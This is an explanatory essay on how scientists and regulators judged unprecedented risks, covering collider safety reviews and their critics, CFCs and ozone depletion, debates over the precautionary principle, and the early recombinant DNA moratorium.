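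Later work strengthened the physicists' conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that igniting the oceans would require seawater with twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. Baum puts the yield of the largest bomb ever tested at about 50 megatons. Although physicists could explain how ignition would happen, it was not a foreseeable harm by the strict test, because they had no reason to give it more than a negligible probability.

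### Black holes, a new vacuum and strangelets

A particle collider smashes together beams of particles moving at nearly the speed of light, which concentrates a great deal of energy in a tiny volume. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei, when a letter to *Scientific American* suggested that it might make a black hole. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm this fear and started another. He replied that a black hole was not credible, but called the production of strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but the press took up the question, and Brookhaven commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek.

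The result was *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues first issued in 1999 and revised in 2000. They quickly dismissed the possibility of black holes. They assumed that all the energy of a collision gathered in the smallest volume they could justify, and calculated that a measure of gravity's strength, which must reach 1 for a black hole to form, would be 10⁻²².

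The second disaster concerned empty space. If the vacuum is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough disturbance might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The reviewers gave most attention to strangelets, which are hypothetical small lumps of strange matter. Ordinary matter is made of two kinds of quark, the particles inside protons and neutrons, and strange matter would also contain a third. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert nearby nuclei into more strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it to survive long enough, a collision to be able to make such a lump, and the lump to have a negative charge, because a positive one would repel nuclei. The reviewers thought each of these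 unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two. A later review argued that the heat of such collisions makes them very unlikely to produce a strangelet.

Later work can weaken theoretical arguments like these. Wilczek had assumed that no accelerator of the time could make a black hole, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions that show up only at very small distances, gravity between particles might be far stronger than he supposed. This mattered little for RHIC, but it made black holes the main worry about the next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

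### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. If high-energy collisions could destroy planets, they should have done so long ago. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the number of cosmic-ray collisions with the number planned at the LHC. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life, while more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programs on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

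The comparison between cosmic rays and colliders is not exact. A cosmic ray hits a stationary planet, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may fly straight through or break apart. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be almost at rest, which would give them time to do harm.

To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues considered the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield the iron in its surface. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck this iron about 10²⁸ times in five billion years without turning the Moon into strange matter. But any strangelets made this way would also have been moving fast. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space and leave slower products. Stars would sweep up any lasting strangelets and explode. The three physicists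 concluded from the number of stellar explosions astronomers see that ten years of RHIC carried a risk of less than 2 in 100 million. Their argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might decay before it reached a star yet live long enough to do its damage on Earth.

For black holes, Ellis and colleagues drew on an analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also one of the reviewers. It has three layers:

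1. A microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once by a process called Hawking radiation. Most physicists accept this, but no experiment has detected the radiation directly.
2. If black holes did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped billions of charged ones made by cosmic rays, and it is still here.
3. Neutral ones could pass through the Earth, but not through white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long before they reached their observed ages.

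### What survival can prove

In its simplest form, the cosmic-ray argument is that collisions must be safe because we are still here. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that this reasoning is subject to a selection effect, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet that has survived. Even if a cosmic disaster sterilized a typical region every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would find that their own planet had a long history without one.

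One way to avoid relying on our own survival as evidence is to look at objects whose destruction we could have outlived, such as other planets and old stars. This works for strangelets and black holes, but not for a change in the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and reach us without warning. Jaffe and colleagues had put the chance that RHIC would trigger such a change at less than 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for collisions between iron nuclei. They divided the number of collisions planned, 2 × 10¹¹, by the roughly 10⁴⁷ that had already occurred naturally in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Their estimate takes our survival as evidence that those natural collisions were harmless.

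Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to try to repair the argument. If disasters were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike less often than about once in a billion years, and that the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² a year. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent called this a fundamental error. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve does not depend on when it formed, since a disaster such as an asteroid strike cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist. His objection seems weakest for vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, because a region that had already decayed would presumably never form habitable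 planets.

By the time they published, RHIC had been running for five years on a safety case with this flaw in it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a careful report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is the probability only if the report's reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

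P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the report's estimate, weighted by the chance that the report is right. The second is the probability of catastrophe if the report is wrong, weighted by the chance that it is wrong. If the report's estimate is 10⁻⁹, the chance of a flawed argument is 10⁻³, and the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is 10⁻⁴, then the first term is just under 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁷. The total is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ for both the chance of a flaw and the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, and get about one in a million.

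A one-in-a-thousand chance that a paper has a serious flaw is not an overly pessimistic assumption. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet analysis by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz takes about thirty steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis has about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

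Weapons designers made such a mistake on 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model had left out the breakup of lithium-7, a material in the bomb, and that reaction turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were expert physicists who knew that the stakes were high, and they were still wrong by a factor of two to four. The RHIC reviewers' calculation for black holes had a margin of 10²², far larger than that error. The margin in the ignition problem was also only a small factor at the highest temperatures, although the physicists there had deliberately exaggerated the danger.

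The hardest number to set is the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails. If it is 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴, the second term falls to 10⁻¹¹ and the report's estimate of one in a billion still holds. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly argued that a loophole in the cosmic-ray evidence does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives out of 6.5 billion, and that the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. The risk would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure and wanted further analysis before the machine started. Many physicists would no doubt have called 0.15% far too high for objects that nobody has ever observed, but that is a judgment about speculative physics, which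 the formula cannot settle.

The formula does not forbid every action, even though nobody can prove beyond all error that dropping a pencil is safe. They reason that no known mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. Where there is a mechanism, safety analysts can do most good by adding arguments that do not share a weakness. The layers of the black-hole analysis work this way. If Hawking's theory failed, the process that could strip a black hole of its charge would probably fail too, because it relies on similar principles. The hole would then stay charged, and the second layer would apply. Such layers protect better than a single argument that puts the probability of disaster very low. Mangano told a conference that the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰, and *Judicial Review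 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

### Physicists as judges of their own experiments

Kent's main objection to the RHIC review concerned who decided that the risk was acceptable. The laboratory had chosen the reviewers, who were physicists with no special training in risk analysis or public policy. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked in its theory division, although CERN described the panel behind its 2003 report as independent.

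In the first version of the RHIC review, the Moon's survival proved only that the chance of destroying the Earth was below about 1 in 10,000 under one set of cautious assumptions, but the reviewers wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the remark, tightened the limit tenfold and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Even the tighter limit allows for up to 60,000 expected deaths in a world population of six billion. The limit that Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had called safe allows for up to 120, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. As he understood it, the American government had authorized RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

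De Rujula, who led a CERN safety panel, replied that it was "absurd" to multiply such a limit by the world's population. The limit is only the highest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, and the true risk may be zero, as Kent accepted. Jaffe and colleagues added that they had never needed the evidence from the Moon's survival, because basic physics ruled out the disaster, and that no limit is possible if critics may assume whatever physics they like. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) had listed ways the limits could fail, but Kent agreed that these left the theoretical case intact. These replies are a good defense of the conclusion that RHIC was safe, but a weaker defense of how the decision was made, because the public had heard that the cosmic-ray evidence was enough by itself.

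Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the result to take part in the assessment. He extended British rules on radioactive waste to the whole human population and arrived at a ceiling on the risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He admitted that such a standard might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. Few people outside physics could check a strangelet calculation, so some of the assessors would still have to be physicists, but they need not work for the laboratory. Kent, for example, was a theorist at Cambridge, and the two people who pointed out the selection effect were Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford.

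## Chlorofluorocarbons: a harm unrecognised for 46 years, and the precautionary principle

People who feared colliders had a specific disaster in mind, so physicists could do calculations about it. But nobody published a warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, when the gases were already in daily use around the world. By most accounts, these compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine date to 1928, and chemists had chosen them because they were so safe to handle.

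Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Rowland (2006) explains in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* that sunlight creates an ozone layer in the stratosphere, 15 to 50 kilometers up, and that this layer absorbs the sun's most energetic ultraviolet light. When the layer thins, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops.

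### The safe refrigerant

Household refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, which are corrosive and toxic, or butane, which is highly flammable, according to Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?*. A leak could kill, and General Motors, whose Frigidaire division made refrigerators, asked its engineer Thomas Midgley for a gas that cooled as well but would not poison people or explode.

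Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne settled on fluorine compounds partly because an inaccurate entry in a reference work had apparently drawn their attention to fluorine, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Many fluorine compounds are poisonous, but the bond between carbon and fluorine seemed unusually stable. They made a series of candidates and tested each for boiling point, flammability and toxicity, the magazine Invention & Technology reports. Dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon 12, did well on all three.

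Luck played a part in the toxicity test. By Midgley's own account, the chemists made their first sample from one of five bottles of an antimony compound, and the guinea pig that breathed it was unharmed. They made the next sample from another bottle, and the guinea pig that breathed it died. Four of the five bottles held an impurity that produced phosgene, a poison gas, and Midgley believed that he would have given up if he had started with one of those. In 1930, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, he filled his lungs with Freon and breathed it out over a candle, which went out.

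Sources disagree about when chlorofluorocarbons were invented. CAMEO's *Freon*, an entry in a museum's database of materials, gives 1928, while EBSCO puts General Motors' request in early 1930. If the later date is right, the danger went unrecognised for 44 years instead of 46.

The tests covered harm to someone standing near the machine, and their results were correct. Edelmann, in *The Life and Legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr*, thinks that the new refrigerators may have saved many lives. Midgley had earlier invented leaded petrol. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison when he put it into fuel, yet the United States began to phase it out only in the mid-1970s, and the European Union banned it in 2000. Lead stayed in use because people did not accept the danger or did not act on it, whereas the delay over CFCs arose almost entirely because no one knew of a mechanism by which they could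 cause harm.

### What nobody knew in 1928

A chemist in 1928 could not have foreseen the damage without several facts that nobody yet knew. The first was how the ozone layer sustains itself. Physicists had measured the layer, but Sydney Chapman did not publish the first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone until 1930. The second was that a trace of another gas can destroy far more than its own weight of ozone. Scientists worked out the reactions that do this in the stratosphere after 1950, and Paul Crutzen showed the importance of nitrogen oxides only in 1970.

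As early as 1934, Ronald Norrish and G. H. Neville published a study of how chlorine breaks down ozone in the presence of light. They worked with gases in a laboratory vessel, and nobody had a reason to connect their results with refrigerators, because nobody knew that Freon would reach the stratosphere or release chlorine there.

The chemist would also have had to guess how much of the gas people would release. A refrigerator holds a small amount in a sealed circuit. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* reports that Freon had 15% of the refrigerant market in 1938, and that its makers then found another use for it, as the propellant in spray cans. A spray can releases all its gas into the air. By 1968, annual sales of spray cans containing CFCs had reached 2.3 billion.

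No one could have noticed the gas building up, either, until James Lovelock, an English scientist, invented the electron capture detector in the late 1950s. It can find certain chlorine compounds at a few parts in a trillion. Lovelock used it to find one of the CFCs in the air over rural Ireland, and in 1971 he took it on a research ship from Britain to the Antarctic. He found the gas all the way south, thousands of miles from the factories and spray cans of the northern hemisphere.

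The amount in the atmosphere roughly matched everything that industry had ever produced, so hardly any of the gas was breaking down. Lovelock thought it might help meteorologists trace the movement of air. In 1973 he wrote in *Nature* that the presence of these compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". He later counted this sentence among his worst blunders, and said he had meant only that the compounds were not toxic at such levels. He had discovered the persistence that made the gases dangerous, but like Midgley he had judged them by their toxicity.

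### The warning of 1974

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. Rowland recalls in *Atmospheric Chemistry* that in 1973 he proposed extending his research to this question to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which had paid for his work on radioactivity since 1956. The commission was funding research driven by curiosity about the atmosphere, and nobody had asked it to look for a hazard. Mario Molina, a young chemist who had just joined Rowland's laboratory, took on the problem. *Nature* received their paper in January 1974 and published it in June.

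Molina and Rowland first looked for anything that might remove CFCs from the lower atmosphere. The gases barely dissolve in water, so rain and the sea do not remove them. They do not react with the substances that clean other pollutants out of the air, and sunlight near the ground passes through them without effect. They can only drift upward, and the two chemists worked out what happens next:

1. At 20 to 40 kilometers, a CFC molecule meets short-wave ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground. The light knocks off a chlorine atom (Cl).
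2. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom is free again and attacks another ozone molecule.

Each round turns one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine unchanged. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. The cycle stops mainly when a chlorine atom reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride. But chlorine reacts with methane about a thousand times less readily than with ozone, and the greater amount of ozone can make the methane reaction another ten times less likely. On those figures, a chlorine atom could react with ozone about ten thousand times before it reacted with methane. Other reactions could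 later release it from the hydrogen chloride to start again.

The quantities were worrying too. Industry made about 800,000 tons of the two main CFCs in 1972, and American production of such compounds had been growing by 8.7% a year, a rate that doubles output in a little over eight years. In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production. Molina and Rowland calculated that a CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years. If it lasted 100 years and output stayed constant, the gas would accumulate until the air held 100 years' worth of production, twenty times as much as in 1974. They gave a range of 10 to 30 times.

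To judge whether chlorine from CFCs would matter, Molina and Rowland compared it with nitric oxide from aircraft exhaust. Scientists had estimated that a fleet of high-flying aircraft would release enough nitric oxide to reduce ozone by 6%. At the 1972 rate of production, CFCs would eventually release one chlorine atom for every molecule of nitric oxide from that fleet, and the chlorine cycle destroyed ozone faster. Molina and Rowland also pointed out that CFCs take years to rise. If ozone were ever seen to fall because of them, the loss would keep growing for some time after production stopped, and recovery might take as long as the gas lasts.

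Nobody had measured any loss of ozone. The evidence was laboratory reaction rates, a simple model of how air mixes upward, and Lovelock's samples. Molina and Rowland admitted that their figure for the strength of ultraviolet light at 30 kilometers might be wrong by a factor of two or three, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles. Even so, they had a mechanism and good reason to give it a substantial probability, so by the strict test the harm was foreseeable in 1974.

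### From spray cans to a treaty

CFC manufacturers answered that this was an unproven theory. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. DuPont did not say what would count as reputable evidence or who would decide.

In 1977 Congress set a lower standard by amending the Clean Air Act to require the government to control substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and, through it, public health. In 1978 federal agencies used other powers to ban CFCs in nearly all spray cans. By then many Americans had stopped buying the cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans, but most of Europe did much less.

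CFCs in spray cans were easy to ban because people could use pumps, roll-on deodorants or other propellants instead. The ban did not cover refrigerators, insulating foam or the cleaning of electronic parts, for which there were no such ready substitutes. As these uses grew, world production of CFCs rose back toward its earlier peak by the mid-1980s.

The science also seemed to be growing less alarming. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. By then, someone who had opposed the aerosol ban could reasonably have concluded that they had been right.

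In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. They had measured the ozone from the ground with an old instrument. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

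No model had predicted this ozone hole. It was caused by reactions on particles, a gap that Molina and Rowland had acknowledged in 1974. Very cold air over Antarctica forms thin clouds high in the stratosphere, and on their surfaces harmless chlorine compounds turn into reactive ones. When the sun returns in spring, these destroy most of the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. Molina and Rowland had been right about which gases would do the damage and how chlorine destroys ozone, but had not foreseen where or how fast the damage would happen. The official estimates of 1984, which had made the risk look small, were much further from the truth.

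Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the ozone hole. Its first version required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments from 1990 on turned this into a complete phase-out, with extra time and money for poorer countries. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

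The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a web page of the American atmospheric agency NOAA, contains the executive summary of the next edition, whose full report is due at the end of 2026. That edition also covers how ozone would be affected by spraying particles into the stratosphere, a proposed way to cool the climate, so the assessors are studying this risk before anyone has created it.

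More recent estimates put Antarctic recovery somewhat later. According to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which reports NOAA and NASA findings, researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that space debris and emissions of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay global recovery by up to a decade. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mostly because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the polar air cold. A NASA scientist estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level.

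If governments had waited for measured damage, they would have had no reason to act before 1985. The 1974 warning gave them eleven years to study the problem, look for substitutes and set up negotiations, although most made only partial use of that time.

### What a review in 1928 could have caught

If a committee with power to delay Freon had met in 1928, it would have asked whether the gas was poisonous, flammable or explosive. A thorough committee might also have asked what Freon turned into in a flame, and found that some of the products were toxic. The committee would still have approved Freon after comparing it with sulfur dioxide. Nobody on the committee could have described how Freon might harm the ozone layer, so ozone loss was not a foreseeable harm in 1928.

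The committee might still have helped by approving Freon on condition that it be reviewed again if production passed some level, or if the gas turned up in the open air far from where people used it. Setting these conditions would not have required a theory of ozone, only the suspicion that a very stable substance released in huge amounts has to go somewhere. The condition on production would have been met long before 1974, but reviewers in the 1950s would still have lacked the chemistry and, for most of the decade, the detector. The condition on spread would have been met when Lovelock found the gas over the Atlantic, only about two years before Molina and Rowland did their work. A well-designed review in 1928 would therefore probably have shortened the recognition gap by a few years, or by a decade if somebody had looked for the gas as soon as the detector existed.

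### A rule for acting before proof

The American ban of 1978 was based on a theory, without any measured loss of ozone. Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to make a policy of acting before harm has been measured. The idea entered West German environmental law in the 1970s, and the phrase "precautionary measures" appears in the preamble of the Montreal Protocol.

Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states shall not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further. It says that when an activity raises threats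 of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that the proponent of the activity should bear the burden of proof.

Rio is a weak version of the principle. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not specify when a government must act, and it covers only serious harms and cost-effective measures. Wingspread is stronger because it calls for action, applies to any threat of harm, and puts the burden of showing that an activity is safe on the person who wants to carry it out. The strongest versions forbid an activity until its proponents have shown that it carries no serious risk.

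Hardly anyone rejects the weak version of the precautionary principle, so some critics dismiss it as a truism. But the CFC makers of the 1970s argued that governments should wait for proof, and the Rio wording would have ruled out that argument. It would not have settled whether to ban CFCs only in spray cans or in refrigerators as well. Strong versions are more definite about what to do, but they do more harm when the threat is imaginary. The European Environment Agency has reviewed how often threats have turned out to be imaginary.

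Even the Wingspread wording would have allowed Freon in 1928, because it applies only when an activity "raises threats of harm", and nobody had seen any such threat. To stop Freon, a rule would have had to require proof that it could do no harm of any kind, known or unknown. Nobody could have proved that for Freon or any rival gas, so the rule would have left people with the refrigerants that were already poisoning them, or with none.

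### When the ban may be the catastrophe

Philosophers and lawyers have turned this difficulty into a general objection. Neil Manson points out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that every version of the principle specifies the damage, how much evidence of it is needed, and the remedy. Someone who wants to stop research that might destroy civilization is likely to ask for very little evidence, because they think a mere possibility is enough when the stakes are so high. The principle then becomes a rule that nobody should take an action that might lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe is.

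Manson replies that the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause an economic collapse, the collapse could bring extremists to power, and they could start a nuclear war. This scenario is far-fetched, but the rule does not allow anyone to dismiss it on those grounds, so it forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them. Manson compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The usual objection to Pascal is that some other god might punish that belief.

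The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that strong versions of the principle paralyze decision makers because every option carries risks. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear what is new or easy to picture and give less thought to benefits they will never receive.

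In 2005 the philosopher Steve Clarke applied the objection to proposals to halt research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He concluded that versions of the precautionary principle strong enough to justify major restrictions lead to contradictory recommendations, while weaker versions avoid the contradiction but do not justify the restrictions. The contradiction arises in the strong versions because halting research can prevent some harms and allow others. Halting research in genetic engineering, for example, might prevent the creation of a deadly organism, but it might also prevent the discovery of a vaccine against a natural one.

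### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's test of consistency

Two philosophers have tried to build a version that is strong enough to be useful but does not forbid everything. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from maximin, a rule that tells people to compare the worst outcomes of their options and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between a poor job in his own city and a good one that he must fly to. The plane might crash, so maximin tells him to stay at home. Gardiner would use it only when four conditions hold:

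- Decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

He took the first three from the philosopher John Rawls and added the last.

The ozone case fits these conditions well, and they help to explain the order in which governments acted. Nobody had reliable probabilities in 1978, and the official estimates would soon swing between 2% and 16%. A serious loss of ozone was unacceptable, and it was realistic because it had a known mechanism. People who gave up CFC spray cans lost very little, since a pump or a roll-on did the same job. They would have lost far more by giving up refrigerators, so refrigerators did not meet the second condition until chemists found substitutes for the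 CFCs.

Gardiner's version also excludes Manson's story about emissions and nuclear war, because the story is not realistic. But if both the research and the ban could realistically end in disaster, the cautious option no longer guarantees an acceptable outcome, and the conditions for using maximin do not hold. Gardiner's principle then yields no advice, which is better than contradictory advice but does not help anyone decide. His first and last conditions are also in tension, since calling an outcome realistic already implies something about its probability.

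Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), addresses the contradiction by requiring a precaution to be proportional to the threat. Proportionality includes consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. It also includes efficiency, which means that people should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions. If a bare possibility of disaster counts against both the research and the ban, the standard of evidence is too low, and whoever is applying the principle must raise it. A natural way to do so is to require a scientifically plausible mechanism for the harm. In 1974 scientists had such a mechanism for CFCs, but nobody had one by which a ban on spray cans would lead to a catastrophe, so at this standard the principle supports the ban without also forbidding it.

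This removes the logical objection, because Clarke's choice between contradiction and weakness depends on treating every imaginable disaster alike. Steel's version can justify strict measures when the evidence for one danger is clearly better than the evidence for the other. Sunstein himself came to accept something close to this in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which defends a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst risks, provided that regulators also count the risks and costs of the precautions. Efficiency matters for research in particular, because a ban is seldom the only possible precaution. Reviewers can ask for containment or a smaller experiment, and these are much less likely than a ban to cause a disaster of their own.

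Neither reply settles a case with good evidence for both dangers. American physicists faced such a case in 1940. Continuing their work on fission might produce an atomic bomb, and stopping it might leave Hitler as the only person with one. Both outcomes were realistic and had a plausible mechanism. Gardiner's conditions do not hold here, and at Steel's standard the principle counts against stopping as well as against continuing. It does not count against the secrecy that Szilard proposed, because secrecy let the research continue.

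## Recombinant DNA: researchers who paused their own work

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, until somebody had worked out how dangerous the experiments were. This went further than Szilard's request in 1939 that physicists keep their results quiet while they carried on experimenting. The biologists' colleagues complied. The conference that ended the pause, held at Asilomar on the Californian coast in February 1975, became the standard example of scientists governing themselves.

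### A tumor virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to find out whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells, and he chose SV40, a monkey virus. According to Yi (2025), his graduate student Janet Mertz began studying SV40 in December 1970 and proposed putting molecules containing its DNA into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

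Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts Pollack's reasons. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumor cells. If gut bacteria picked up its genes and spread, people might end up carrying those genes. Pollack thought Berg should at least use a carrier that could not grow in a bacterium that lives in people. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

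Pollack could explain how the harm might happen but not how likely it was. The best evidence came from the accidental contamination of polio vaccine. Manufacturers had grown the vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and some lots given to the public around 1960 contained live SV40. In January 1973, about a hundred scientists reviewed the risks of tumor viruses at the first, less famous Asilomar conference. They found no sign of unusual cancers among several million people who had received the vaccine, and no proof that any known virus caused human cancer. This was reassuring about SV40 itself, but nobody knew what its genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

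The scientists at that meeting disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with controlling cancer. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, replied that the people who died might have no connection with the experiments or share in the fame.

Berg had already asked other scientists for their opinions and, in the autumn of 1971, put off the step that worried Pollack. His group later built the hybrid molecule in a test tube but did not put it into *E. coli*.

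### The moratorium of 1974

One laboratory's decision to pause mattered less once the experiment became easy. In 1972 researchers in California isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to join two plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA, and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this work at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

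Two young researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning the participants decided in about half an hour to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. Singer and Söll drafted the letter, which *Science* published in September. In it they warned that hybrid plasmids or viruses might have effects nobody could predict.

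The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and some planned the same kind of tumor-virus experiment that he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. When the committee met in April 1974, Norton Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter, published that July, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

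- making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to produce toxins;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They also asked researchers to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to plasmids, and called for an advisory committee and an international conference.

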